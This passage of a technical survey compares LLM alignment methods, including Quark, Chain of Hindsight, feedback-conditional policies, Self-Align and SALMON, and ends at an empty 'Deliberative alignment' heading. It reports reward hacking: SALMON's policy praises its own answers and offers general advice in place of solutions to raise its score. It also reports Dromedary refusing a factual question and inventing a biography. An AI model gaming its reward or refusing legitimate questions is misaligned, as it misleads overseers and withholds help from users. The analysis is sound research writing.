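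The repetition test used a smaller GPT-2 model, eight bins, and a reward for varied wording, calculated by multiplying the shares of two-, three- and four-word sequences that are unique. The main comparison was with unlikelihood training, a loss that directly lowers the probability of repeated words. Raters scored overall quality out of 5, giving Quark 2.77, unlikelihood training 3.00, the two combined 3.87, and human-written text 4.07. Quark alone therefore did worse than a loss built to reduce repetition, but combining the two did much better than either alone.

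None of the three rewards came from human preferences, which Lu and colleagues named as a topic for future work. AlpacaFarm, a later comparison of methods, tested a variant of Quark on human preferences.

### Which parts matter

The researchers also removed or changed one part of the method at a time and measured the effect on the toxicity task. The first row below is standard Quark.

| How new samples are drawn | Bins used for training | Average maximum toxicity | Perplexity |
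|---|---|---|---|
| Top token | All | 0.194 | 12.72 |
| Random token | All | 0.286 | 12.40 |
| Reference model | All | 0.291 | 12.53 |
| Top token | Top only | 0.115 | 21.92 |
| No token | Top only | 0.263 | 14.19 |

Conditioning on the top bin's token during sampling clearly matters. Without it, the pool never fills with better answers, and the model can only learn to reproduce the best of what it would have written anyway. Sampling more often within the same number of training steps also lowered toxicity.

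Training on the top bin alone lowered toxicity the most but made the text much less natural and less varied, which Lu and colleagues attribute to overfitting. This supports keeping the bad samples. The method in the last row is closer to RAFT, since it filters the samples and uses no token, and it did worse than Quark on both measures. But it also did far worse on toxicity than the method in the row above. Those two methods should behave much alike, because a token that never changes carries no information. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so the last row is weak evidence against filtering.

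Increasing Q lowered toxicity and raised perplexity a little, as expected from stronger selection. Removing the KL penalty left toxicity almost unchanged, at 0.192, and raised perplexity only from 12.72 to 13.29. Replacing the exact KL divergence with the sampled estimate raised perplexity to 13.86, which is worse than with no penalty.

### SteerLM: several ratings at once

*SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applied reward conditioning to a chatbot, using human ratings. The team, at the chipmaker Nvidia, is not the group behind RAFT. They started from Open Assistant, a public dataset in which people had rated answers for quality, humour, toxicity and other attributes. They trained one model to predict these ratings on a scale from 0 to 9 and used it to label a larger collection of conversations. They then fine-tuned a second model to write each answer given the prompt and a line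 of ratings, such as "quality:6, humor:9". To generate answers with this model, they set quality and helpfulness to 9 and the other attributes to 0.

One of their tests isolates the effect of the labels. A 43-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on all of Open Assistant without ratings, reached 79.7% of ChatGPT-3.5's score when GPT-4 graded the answers. Adding the human ratings to the same text raised this to 96.2%. The final version reached 104.2%, and human judges also ranked it above ChatGPT-3.5, although the margins of error overlapped. Its answers were about 60% longer, which may have influenced both GPT-4 and the human judges in its favor.

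SteerLM also has a step like Quark's loop. The model generates new answers with quality set to 9, the rating model scores them, and training continues on the results. One round added only half a percentage point. Fresh samples probably mattered more for Quark because its pool contained only the model's own text, whereas the Open Assistant dataset already included many good human-written answers.

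A model that can produce bad text on request is also a risk. Raising SteerLM's toxicity setting from 0 to 9 increased its measured toxicity from 0.063 to 0.104. The Nvidia team suggests letting users change only some of the settings. For Quark, Lu and colleagues suggest deleting the low reward tokens before releasing the model, which makes bad text harder to request but doesn't rule it out.

A model asked for an answer with a given rating may produce one that doesn't deserve it, and *HelpSteer2* (2024) points out that nothing in SteerLM's original training enforces a match. Its revised method samples several answers and trains the model towards the distribution that the rating model implies, much as Bayes' rule does in the two-bin example. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) found that its own version of SteerLM drifted far from the fine-tuned model and reached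 a very high perplexity, while DPO did not. One likely reason is that SteerLM learns mostly from other writers' answers, while Quark learns from the model's own samples.

### Quantiles without tokens, and labels without rewards

*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) keeps Quark's idea of replacing a reward with its rank, but drops the bins and reward tokens. Its method, QRPO, ranks each answer against the reference model's answers to the same prompt, so a prompt whose answers all score low is not a problem. This rank is the quantity F(y) from the best-of-N formula.

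QRPO uses the rank to compute the best policy for the RLHF objective. The usual obstacle is the total in that policy's formula, which runs over every possible answer. DPO avoids the total by comparing two answers, so that it cancels out. But if the reward is a rank, it is spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the prompt, and the total is always

$$Z = \beta\,(e^{1/\beta} - 1)$$

QRPO can therefore compute a target for a single answer and train the policy to match it. With β = 0.1, Z is about 2,200. An answer that outranks 90% of the reference model's answers should become 3.7 times as likely as before, and a median answer about one-fifteenth as likely. The resulting policy approximates best-of-N with N = 1/β + 1, which is 11 here.

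In practice, the developer estimates each rank using between one and 20 reference answers. Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO with DPO and two related methods, but not with Quark. On programming problems, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model initially passed 20.9% of test cases on average. This rose to 32.7% after QRPO and 30.2% after DPO, but fell to 18.8% after fine-tuning on correct solutions alone. On chat, QRPO scored highest with the Llama model and about the same as the other methods with Mistral 7B.

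*Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also trains on labelled text, but without a reward. It adds the labels during pretraining, building on work from 2023 that marked passages as good or bad. Its model, Mancelle-3B, has 844 labels for features of the text that follows, and these are generated automatically from another model's internal activity. Developers don't have to decide in advance which qualities they will want to control.

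The labels also reach Mancelle-3B through a separate channel that the text can't alter. Quark's reward token lacks this protection because it sits in the same sequence as the prompt. An ordinary model infers from context what kind of text it is writing, so a hostile prompt can change what it writes. In the researchers' tests, Mancelle-3B responded more strongly to steering than comparable open models did to prompts or to changes in their internal activity, and the steering continued to work against prompts optimised to undo it.

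## Chain of Hindsight: putting good and bad answers in one training text

Chain of Hindsight puts a bad answer and a good answer to the same prompt into one training text and marks them with ordinary words such as "bad" and "good", whereas Quark labels each answer separately with a reward token. Liu and colleagues wanted to learn from the rejected answers in preference data, which supervised fine-tuning discards, without training a reward model. They took the idea from hindsight experience replay, a reinforcement learning technique that treats a failed attempt at one goal as a successful attempt at another. Similarly, Chain of Hindsight uses a poor summary as a correct example of a bad one.

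### How a preference pair becomes a training text

The software picks a template and fills in the two answers. This invented example uses one of the paper's templates for summaries:

> My flatmate borrowed my bicycle without asking and brought it back with a bent wheel. He has promised twice to fix it, and I've been taking the bus to work for a month. Should I pay for the repair and send him the bill? a bad summary is: **My flatmate has borrowed a bicycle.** a good summary is: **My flatmate bent my bicycle's wheel and hasn't fixed it. Should I pay for the repair and bill him?**

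The model trains by predicting the next token, but only the tokens in bold count towards the loss, not the post or the labels. When the model predicts the good summary, its input includes the post, the bad summary and both labels. After training, the developer adds only a positive label, such as "a good summary is:", after the prompt, and the model continues from there.

The training objective has two parts:

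$$\max_\pi \; \sum_i m_i \log \pi(s_i \mid \tilde s_{<i}) \; + \; \lambda \log \pi(z)$$

Here $s$ is the training text, and $m_i$ is 1 for tokens in an answer and 0 for the others. The symbol $\tilde s_{<i}$ stands for the earlier tokens with a few hidden, and $z$ is a passage of ordinary pretraining text.

A good answer often shares most of its words with the bad one, so the model could predict much of it by copying earlier tokens. To discourage this, Liu and colleagues hide a random 0% to 5% of those tokens during training. In an early version of the paper, they hid 15%.

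The pretraining term, weighted by λ = 1.5, guards against overfitting to a limited set of answers. Its text comes from the Pile, a large public collection. Liu and colleagues found that the term made the model's sentences more natural. Like the KL penalty in RLHF, it helps keep the model good at predicting general text, but unlike that penalty, it doesn't directly limit how far the model's answers to prompts can move from the original model's.

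The paper is inconsistent about which answers count towards the loss. Its formula includes every answer in the text, as in the example above, but its description of training includes only the last one. The instructions for the public code support the formula. They describe a variant that trains on single labelled answers as "not predicting sequence of outputs", which implies that ordinary training predicts both answers. The choice may matter little, since the early version of the paper reported no benefit from also predicting the other answers.

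By default, the code mixes four kinds of text: a good answer alone with its label, a bad answer alone with its label, and both answers together in either order. The model therefore learns to write bad answers as well as good ones, whichever loss the developers use. About half of the texts contain a single answer and so no chain. These are the same as the texts in conditional fine-tuning, a simpler method that labels each answer as good or bad and trains on it separately.

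### What perfect training would produce

Suppose the reference model writes both answers in every pair and people always prefer the one with the higher reward. The preferred answer is then the better of two independent draws, which is best-of-2. In the four-answer example, its mean reward is 1.54, compared with 1.0 for a single draw. If people's choices were as noisy as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts, the mean would be 1.37.

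These figures include pairs in which both draws give the same answer, so nobody can choose between them. Suppose that the developers drop these pairs and that the labels contain no noise. The table gives the distribution of the good answer for each bad answer that comes before it.

| Bad answer in the text | B | C | D | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 1.91 |
| A | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 1.67 |
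| B | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 2.33 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.00 |

When B is shown as the bad answer, the good one must be C or D, and the mean rises to 2.33. The mean falls to 1.67 when A is shown, because almost any answer beats A. Weighted by how often each bad answer occurs, the last three rows average 1.91, the same as the first row. The bad answer therefore gives the model a minimum for how good the other answer in the pair must be, but it doesn't make the good answers in the data any better.

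A user's prompt contains no bad answer, so the first row applies. Conditional fine-tuning has the same target, so the two methods would give the same policy with unlimited data and perfect training. Any advantage for Chain of Hindsight must come from learning more from limited data.

Chain of Hindsight's gains may come partly from showing the model two answers to the same prompt together. The answers share a topic and many of their words, so after reading the first, the model can easily predict the shared material in the second. More of the remaining loss then comes from the places where the answers differ, and the labels help the model predict those differences. A model trained on the same answers in separate texts has to learn what separates good from bad across thousands of unrelated prompts. The overlap also makes it easy for the model to copy from the first answer, so the masking may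 matter.

The chain could also help if the user does supply a bad answer. If the model's first attempt is B, the user can label it as bad and ask for a better one, and the target becomes 2.33. Liu and colleagues tried something similar by asking for a standard summary and then twice for an improvement on the previous one. The Chain of Hindsight model's summaries improved with each request, while the RLHF model's did not.

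The method learns from a fixed dataset, whereas RAFT and Quark draw new samples. With pairs, its target is therefore limited to the better of two existing answers. Longer chains raise that limit if people have ranked more than two answers, but the longer training texts take more compute to process. Liu and colleagues suggest repeating the procedure on new preferences as future work.

### The GPT-J experiments

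Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model from 2021, on three public datasets of human feedback. These were the WebGPT project's comparisons of web answers, Anthropic's dialogues, and the Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues collected. Seventy-five hired labelers compared the fine-tuned model's outputs with those of models trained by other methods, and could call a pair a tie.

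Raters preferred Chain of Hindsight's summaries to RLHF's by 45.3% to 30.8%, and to those from conditional fine-tuning by 42.3% to 29.6%, averaged over accuracy, coherence and coverage. The table shows the percentage of dialogue comparisons that Chain of Hindsight won and lost.

| Compared with | Helpfulness: won, lost | Harmlessness: won, lost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J without fine-tuning | 49.4, 15.8 | 49.6, 14.5 |
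| Fine-tuning on preferred answers | 34.7, 19.6 | 44.0, 18.6 |
| Conditional fine-tuning | 31.3, 21.8 | 42.4, 22.4 |
| Fine-tuning with an unlikelihood loss | 55.3, 13.4 | 56.8, 14.5 |
| RLHF with PPO | 33.4, 25.8 | 40.3, 20.9 |

The comparison with conditional fine-tuning is the most informative, because that method uses the same answers and labels without joining the answers in one text. Chain of Hindsight clearly beat it on both tasks, which supports the idea that it helps to contrast good and bad answers directly. But conditional fine-tuning may be easy to beat, since binary reward conditioning did poorly in the later AlpacaFarm comparison.

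A model trained with the unlikelihood loss on rejected answers did even worse against Chain of Hindsight than the untrained model did. A rejected answer is mostly ordinary, correct language, so making all of its tokens less likely can damage the model. Chain of Hindsight avoids this by making bad answers more likely only after a negative label.

The evidence that Chain of Hindsight outperforms RLHF is weaker. Liu and colleagues built the PPO baseline themselves and, for fairness, gave every method the same hyperparameters. Settings that suit supervised training could easily have made PPO perform worse. The training answers also came from other models, including systems built on GPT-3, and GPT-J could improve by imitating them. A model trained with PPO learns from its own samples, so it would gain less from those answers.

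The dialogue test was also somewhat artificial. Live conversations would have been too expensive, so the researchers took recorded ones and replaced each of the assistant's replies with one from the model under test. The human messages stayed the same, so a person's next message could respond to something the new model had never written. In an automatic test, the models had to pick the preferred dialogue from a pair. Chain of Hindsight had the highest accuracy, but recognising a better dialogue is a different skill from writing one. An early version of the paper reported the same human ratings for the comparison with untrained GPT-J, but listed 15 labelers instead of 75, which makes it harder to tell how precise the percentages are.

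On summaries, Chain of Hindsight did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning with the smallest models but overtook it as model size increased. This fits the contrast explanation, because a model can benefit from a bad answer in its context only if it can compare long passages. The results for GPT-J may therefore understate what the method could do with a much larger model, although PPO might also improve with size.

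Training didn't harm GPT-J's other abilities. Across 22 standard language tasks, its average score rose by 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points, depending on how many examples the prompt contained. Liu and colleagues contrast this with a decline under ordinary fine-tuning, but that decline was only 0.06 points and appeared in just one of the three prompt settings.

The paper also compares Chain of Hindsight with Koala, a chatbot trained to imitate ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. Chain of Hindsight matched Koala when trained only on the older feedback datasets, and beat it when trained on both those datasets and the ChatGPT conversations. Adding good and bad examples from weaker models can therefore improve on training with only good examples from a stronger one.

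### How much the wording of the feedback adds

The labels that Liu and colleagues call natural language feedback come from a short list of templates. The templates vary in wording, for example "a worse answer is:" or "you are an unhelpful assistant:", but don't describe what is wrong with a particular answer. Three of the 24 templates printed in the paper attach the positive label to the rejected answer. This is probably a misprint, since training on them would teach the model the opposite of what the developers want.

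The varied wording helped only a little. Labelers preferred the full method in 15.1% of comparisons and a version with plain binary feedback in 10.6%, and called the other 74.3% ties. The plain version beat RLHF by 42.4% to 32.1%. The researchers later simplified the templates in their code and reported similar performance. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the labeled pair.

### Feedback-conditional policies

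Written feedback can include details that a "good" or "bad" label or a numerical reward would lose, such as that a solution is correct but long-winded. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, train on such comments directly. They put the comment before the prompt and fine-tune the model to produce the answer that received it. Each text holds one answer, so this is conditional fine-tuning with free text in place of a fixed label.

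They call the result a feedback-conditional policy. With perfect training, it weights each answer's reference probability by the chance that a reviewer would write the requested comment about it. This is the same use of Bayes' rule as in Quark, with the comment in place of the reward bin. Suppose reviewers call answer A "clear and complete" 0% of the time, B 10%, C 50% and D 90%. When a user asks for a "clear and complete" answer, the policy gives B with probability 0.14, C with 0.45 and D with 0.41, for a mean reward of 2.27. The feedback-conditional policy is also the best policy for the RLHF objective with β = 1 if the reward is the logarithm of the chance that a reviewer would write the comment about the answer.

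The hope is that feedback written in words lets the model combine what it learns from different comments. For example, a model trained on answers described as "correct but long-winded" and "concise but wrong" might respond sensibly to a request for a correct and concise answer, even if few training answers were both.

Luo and colleagues tested the method mainly on mathematics, with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that had not been trained to follow instructions. The first stage uses a fixed dataset:

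1. The model writes eight answers to each problem.
2. The researchers drop problems on which all eight are right or all eight are wrong, and keep one right and one wrong answer for each of the rest.
3. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, writes a comment on each answer.
4. The model trains on the answers with their comments in front.

A second stage works much like Quark's loop. The model receives a positive comment drawn from a pool and writes an answer to match it. GPT-5-nano then writes a new comment on that answer, and the model trains on the answer paired with the new comment instead of the original. If the original comment was "correct and clear" but the answer is muddled, the model trains on it as an example of a muddled answer.

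| Training | Average accuracy on five mathematics tests | Average accuracy on three general reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 38.7% |
| Filtered fine-tuning on correct answers | 30.4% | 44.6% |
| Feedback-conditional policy, first stage | 28.8% | 43.5% |
| GRPO | 38.4% | 43.9% |
| Filtered fine-tuning, then GRPO | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Feedback-conditional policy, both stages | 38.7% | 47.8% |

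On the fixed dataset, conditioning on comments did slightly worse than keeping only the correct answers. The large improvement came with fresh samples, as it did with Quark. After both stages, the method did about as well as GRPO. Its 0.3-point lead on mathematics is too small to be meaningful, since changing the batch size alone moved the result by 3.4 points.

GRPO was also at a disadvantage, because Luo and colleagues trained it on numerical scores from GPT-5-nano so that both methods had the same source of feedback. For mathematics, developers would normally check the final answer automatically, which gives a more reliable reward. The researchers also used correctness to select answers in the first stage of training the feedback-conditional policy, and numerical scores to build its pool of positive comments.

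The model learned to use the comments. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, it got 68.5% right when the comment was fully positive and 17.1% when it was fully negative. It had scored 63.8% before training, so learning to write bad answers on request didn't make its good answers worse. A comment that mentioned superfluous code raised the share of answers containing code from 23% to 74%.

The comments don't need to be expert reviews. Accuracy on mathematics was 32.8% with short, informal remarks like those an ordinary user might write, and 35.3% with structured reviews under the same settings. However, GPT-5-nano wrote both kinds, and real users may be less consistent.

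Free-text feedback can also go wrong. When the pool included praise for conciseness, the model wrote short answers, received more praise for conciseness, and trained on ever shorter text until learning became unstable. The researchers had to remove comments about length. This resembles overoptimisation, although no numerical reward was involved. Luo and colleagues argue that their method avoids reward hacking, because GRPO earned higher scores from GPT-5-nano without being more accurate. But GRPO was about as accurate as their method, so the higher scores did no visible harm in this test.

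### Using feedback to find the mistake

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, criticise both Chain of Hindsight and feedback-conditional policies for treating feedback as a goal. Suppose a program crashes because it divides by zero. A feedback-conditional policy trains on the faulty program with the error message in front, so it learns how to write a program that produces this error. The developer then asks the policy for a program that gets better feedback. Nothing in the training points to the line that caused the crash or makes that line less likely in an ordinary answer.

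Their own method, self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), uses feedback as evidence about the answer. The model writes an answer and receives feedback, such as an error message. The same model then reads the question and the feedback, and recomputes the probability of each token in the answer it has already written. Training moves the original predictions towards these new ones. The update for a token depends on

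$$\log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where f is the feedback. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to list all numbers from 1 to n, the model's code includes n, and the feedback is that it shouldn't. If the model gave the "+ 1" that causes this a probability of 0.9 before the feedback and 0.1 afterwards, the value is −2.2, and training makes that token less likely. Tokens that the feedback doesn't affect have values near zero. GRPO, in contrast, gives every token in a failed answer the same negative value.

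Unlike Chain of Hindsight, SDPO is a policy-gradient method, but its results show what detailed feedback can add. On 131 recent programming problems from LiveCodeBench, it raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 27.9% to 48.8%, while GRPO reached 41.2%. When SDPO's values were averaged over the whole answer, so that every token got the same value, the gain was smaller but still larger than GRPO's. The text of the feedback and the ability to locate errors therefore each contributed.

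Hübotter and colleagues also tried a method closer to filtered fine-tuning, which reached 42.7%. The model wrote new answers after reading the feedback, and they fine-tuned it on the successful ones. Their main experiments don't include a feedback-conditional policy, so the results support the criticism only indirectly.

In SDPO, showing the model its failed attempt along with the feedback biased it towards repeating that attempt. New answers led to the same error or test output 30% of the time, compared with 10% when the attempt was left out. Liu and colleagues tried to reduce this copying problem in Chain of Hindsight by hiding tokens. SDPO helped most with the largest models tested and did worse than GRPO on a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, so small models again had trouble using what was in their context.

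Feedback can help even before the model has found any correct answer, when a right-or-wrong reward gives it nothing to learn from. On nine problems that Qwen3-8B almost never solved, training it with SDPO on one problem at a time produced a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for independent sampling, as in best-of-N.

These tests used tasks where a program can check the answer. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) covers more subjective tasks, such as playing a character or imitating a chatbot's users. In its method, called DITTO, another model criticises the policy's first answer, and the policy writes a second one with the criticism in its prompt. GRPO then trains the policy on both answers, using numerical scores. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with DITTO averaged 0.726 across ten tasks, compared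 with 0.678 for ordinary GRPO and 0.533 before training. DITTO beat GRPO on eight of the ten. Language models judged several of the tasks, so the scores partly reflect those models' preferences.

All of these methods need correct feedback. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) warns that a model trained to act on criticism may also follow mistaken criticism. A confident but mistaken explanation could teach the model a false rule that it applies to many answers, whereas a mistaken preference label misleads it about one pair.

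## Self-Align: written principles in place of preference labels

Self-Align fine-tunes a model on answers that the model itself wrote with a list of rules in its prompt. Unlike Chain of Hindsight and feedback-conditional policies, it does not need a person or another model to judge each answer. Sun and colleagues applied it to LLaMA-65B, a Meta model that had not been trained to follow instructions, and called the result Dromedary.

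### One query through the four stages

The first stage produces queries. The researchers took 175 seed tasks from the earlier Self-Instruct project and had LLaMA-65B write new tasks like them. To get harder queries, they added 20 seeds for types of question that models are likely to get wrong, such as questions about future events or the law. For each type, the model listed topics and then wrote questions about them. Together, the two procedures produced 366,718 queries.

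In the second stage, the model's prompt for each query includes 16 numbered principles and five worked examples. The model should discourage illegal or harmful activity (rule 1), admit when it doesn't know something (rule 7), and ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous (rule 10). Rule 9 is that the model has no real-time information. Each worked example has a short passage of "internal thoughts" between the question and the answer, listing the rules that apply. In one example, a user asks about the weather. The internal thoughts are that this needs current information and that rules 3, 7 and 9 apply. The answer suggests a weather website or the news.

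For the directions query, the model wrote similar thoughts and cited rule 9. It replied that it had no live GPS or traffic data and suggested using a navigation app or asking a local. The researchers then filtered out low-quality answers, leaving 258,878 query-answer pairs, or 71% of the total.

The third stage, "principle engraving", fine-tunes the original LLaMA-65B on these pairs without the principles, worked examples or thoughts. The training text for the directions query contains only a short standard introduction, the query and the reply.

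The resulting model often answered too briefly, and it sometimes recited a Wikipedia passage without addressing the question. To fix this, Sun and colleagues added a fourth stage, "verbose cloning". They prompted the third-stage model to act as an assistant that writes long, detailed answers, and had it answer the queries again. They then fine-tuned the original LLaMA-65B on 358,777 of these longer answers, again without the prompt that produced them. For the directions query, the final model would learn from a fuller version of the same advice.

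The long prompt may be part of the reason the answers were short. The principles and examples took up about 1,800 tokens, and the researchers limited each answer in the second stage to 256 tokens. When they later used LLaMA-2, which can read a longer prompt, they wrote better examples and no longer needed the fourth stage.

### Training a model to answer as if it had read the rules

The third and fourth stages both use context distillation, which trains a model to answer without a prompt as it answered with it. Let c be the principles and worked examples, and t the internal thoughts. The third stage maximises

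$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{(t,y)\sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid c,\,x)}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

This is the ordinary supervised objective, but the model that writes the answers sees c and the model in training does not. Ignoring the filter, perfect training would give

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_t \pi_{\text{ref}}(t, y \mid c, x)$$

The new policy gives each answer as often as the prompted model does, regardless of the thoughts that came before it. In the four-answer example, suppose the principles change the probabilities of A, B, C and D from 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3. The trained policy then gives the answers with these new probabilities, even without the principles in its prompt, and the mean reward rises from 1.0 to 1.7. Training doesn't use the rewards, however, so the policy would also have copied the change if the principles had made A more common.

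The third-stage model did better on alignment tests than LLaMA-65B with the principles in its prompt. Sun and colleagues suggest that training directly on good answers generalises better than prompting. The filter may also have helped, because it removed weak answers that the prompted model would still give.

### What the rules depend on

Apart from the filter, nothing in Self-Align scores or ranks the answers. Human judgement enters through fewer than 300 lines of seeds, principles and examples. This saves a lot of labelling, but the model gets no feedback when it applies a rule badly. Quark's reward tokens get their meaning from thousands of scored samples, whereas Self-Align relies on what the model learned in pretraining about what "ethical" or "ambiguous" means and when each applies.

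LLaMA-65B often made mistakes, even in examples the researchers had picked to illustrate the principles. It treated a request for directions to a mall as needing live data, although directions don't really require it. It would have helped the user more by asking which Regency hotel and which mall they meant, as rule 10 recommends. The model refused to name the most lethal narcotic because it reasoned that narcotics are illegal, although the question was factual. When asked for startups founded by former Google, Amazon and Facebook engineers, it said it was drawing on Wikipedia and listed Amazon Web Services, which is part of Amazon.

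The worked examples probably influenced the answers as much as the rules did. The weather example has a small grammatical slip, recommending the user "to" do one thing "or by" doing another, and the model's answer about directions has the same slip.

The final model also failed on questions very close to the worked examples. In one example, a user asks about Zhiqing Sun, the paper's first author, and the assistant asks for more context. Dromedary answered the same question with an invented biography of a professor born in 1966. When asked about the weather in New York, it recited facts about the city's population and area. The assistant in another worked example similarly recites an encyclopedia entry about alpacas, so the model may have learned to recite facts where it should have admitted ignorance. Rule 7 is especially hard to teach this way, because a model can reliably admit ignorance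 only if it can detect when it lacks the information.

### Dromedary's results

Sun and colleagues tested Dromedary on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out false answers, and on the HHH evaluation, in which the model picks the more helpful, honest or harmless of two answers. They compared it with Alpaca and Vicuna, two LLaMA models trained on the output of OpenAI models. Other groups developed both, but the Alpaca-65B in the table is Sun and colleagues' own reproduction.

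| Model | TruthfulQA: truthful | TruthfulQA: truthful and informative | HHH accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 57% | 53% | 77% |
| Alpaca-65B | 47% | 47% | 79% |
| Dromedary after the third stage | 74% | 57% | 85% |
| Dromedary, final | 72% | 61% | 83% |
| Vicuna-13B | 84% | 84% | not tested |
| ChatGPT | not tested | not tested | 87% |

The third stage raised the share of truthful answers by 17 points, but the share that were both truthful and informative rose by only four. An answer that contains nothing specific can count as truthful, and such answers probably account for much of the gain. The last stage recovered some of the lost information. Vicuna, a much smaller model, did far better, but it learned from about 70,000 conversations with ChatGPT and so benefited indirectly from OpenAI's human labels.

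Dromedary also scored 69% on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, ahead of GPT-4, which Sun and colleagues report as a record. They scored each answer option by asking Dromedary separately whether that option was true or false, but they took GPT-4's result from OpenAI, so the two figures may not be comparable.

On the HHH evaluation, most of the improvement over LLaMA-65B came from the harmlessness questions, where accuracy rose from 71% to 91%. Accuracy on the honesty questions rose only from 72% to 74%, a difference of about one question, since each category has around 50.

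The researchers call the drop in multiple-choice scores after the last stage a "verbose tax". On the HHH evaluation, the drop from 85% to 83% is about four questions out of 200, which is only weak evidence of a real loss. They also had GPT-4 compare answers to open-ended questions. Dromedary beat Alpaca and OpenAI's older Text-Davinci-003 but lost to ChatGPT and Vicuna. Dromedary's prompt included two example conversations for this test, so its result doesn't come from training alone.

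No people judged the answers, and the researchers didn't remove individual principles to see which ones mattered. They list both as future work. They also acknowledge that Dromedary sometimes invents facts, which violates its principles, and warn that the method doesn't guarantee good behaviour.

### Critique and revision in Constitutional AI

At Anthropic, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, had already trained models on written principles, but they applied the principles after the model had answered. The supervised stage of their method works as follows:

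1. A helpful model answers a prompt designed to draw out harmful content.
2. The model criticises its answer according to one of 16 principles, chosen at random.
3. The model rewrites the answer in response to the criticism.
4. After four rounds of criticism and revision, the researchers fine-tune a pretrained model on all the revised answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.

In one example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. The criticism is that this invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal, and the revised answer advises against accessing the wifi.

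In Bai and colleagues' method, each criticism uses a single principle, so the list of principles can be any length, while Self-Align has to fit every rule into one prompt. But the model must follow instructions well enough to criticise itself. Bai and colleagues used a model trained by RLHF on human judgements of helpfulness, so their method removes human labels only for harmlessness. Self-Align starts from a model with no such training.

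Bai and colleagues also ran some of the tests that are missing for Self-Align. Using more principles had no significant effect on the revised answers' harmlessness scores from a reward model. With large models, asking directly for a revision worked almost as well as asking for a criticism first. The criticisms were often inaccurate or exaggerated, yet the revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers. It seems that a general request to make the answer harmless produced most of the improvement, and that the exact wording of the principles mattered less.

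In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the supervised model writes pairs of answers to harmful prompts, and another model picks the better one according to a principle. These choices, together with human preferences about helpfulness, are used to train a reward model for RLHF. In comparisons by human raters, the supervised model was more harmless than a model trained by RLHF for helpfulness alone, but less harmless than one trained by RLHF for both qualities. It was less helpful than either. The model produced by the reinforcement learning stage was significantly more harmless than all three.

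Reinforcement learning also led to overoptimisation. Models trained for too long became harsh, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers. Even so, Bai and colleagues dropped the context distillation step they had used in earlier work, because they thought reinforcement learning improved models much more than distillation did.

### Why SALMON went back to reinforcement learning

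Within months, Self-Align's developers also noted in *SALMON* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) that methods that train a model on its own output still performed worse than RLHF. They wanted the benefits of reinforcement learning without human labels. Developers using RLHF have to keep collecting new preferences because the policy learns to exploit the reward model. Meta, for example, collected them weekly while training LLaMA-2-Chat.

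SALMON instead uses a reward model that takes written principles as input along with the answer, so developers can change what it rewards by editing the principles. To create the training data, the policy compares two answers under each principle separately. The difference between the log-probabilities of the two choices measures the strength of the preference under that principle. Each training example includes a random selection of principles, some of them reversed, and the selected principle that produces the strongest preference determines the label.

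Suppose the principle of concision favours the first answer by 1.5 and the principle of ethics favours the second by 0.4. The label is then "first answer". If the example contains the reversed principle of concision, which calls for an answer that avoids the point, the label becomes "second answer". The same two answers can therefore have opposite labels, so the reward model can't predict the label without using the principles.

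The researchers then trained the policy with PPO, giving the reward model three random principles for each prompt. In early runs, the policy learned to raise its score by giving general advice in place of a solution, praising its own answer, or adding unnecessary lessons. They wrote a new principle against each habit and kept the same reward model. They report that this was very effective, although somebody still has to notice each habit before writing a principle against it.

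The resulting model, Dromedary-2, started from LLaMA-2-70B trained with an improved version of Self-Align. Scores before and after PPO show what reinforcement learning added. MT-Bench tests two-turn conversations, with GPT-4 grading the answers out of 10.

| Model | MT-Bench | First turn | Second turn | TruthfulQA: truthful | TruthfulQA: truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dromedary-2 before PPO | 6.91 | 7.48 | 6.34 | 89% | 75% |
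| Dromedary-2 after PPO | 7.37 | 7.77 | 6.96 | 98% | 84% |
| LLaMA-2-Chat-70B | 6.88 | 7.04 | 6.73 | not reported | 64% |

After the supervised stage alone, the model's MT-Bench performance matched that of LLaMA-2-Chat, which Meta had trained with more than 1.4 million human preference labels. PPO then improved every score, with the larger gain on the second turn of a conversation. The researchers left alternatives to PPO for future work, so the results show that training against this reward model helped, but not that reinforcement learning was necessary.

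Sun and colleagues report using no human preference labels for Dromedary-2, which is misleading. They collected no new labels, but they first trained the reward model on existing public data that included 160,000 human preferences from Anthropic. They again used no human judges, and the model still invented facts and made reasoning errors.

### Deliberative alignment

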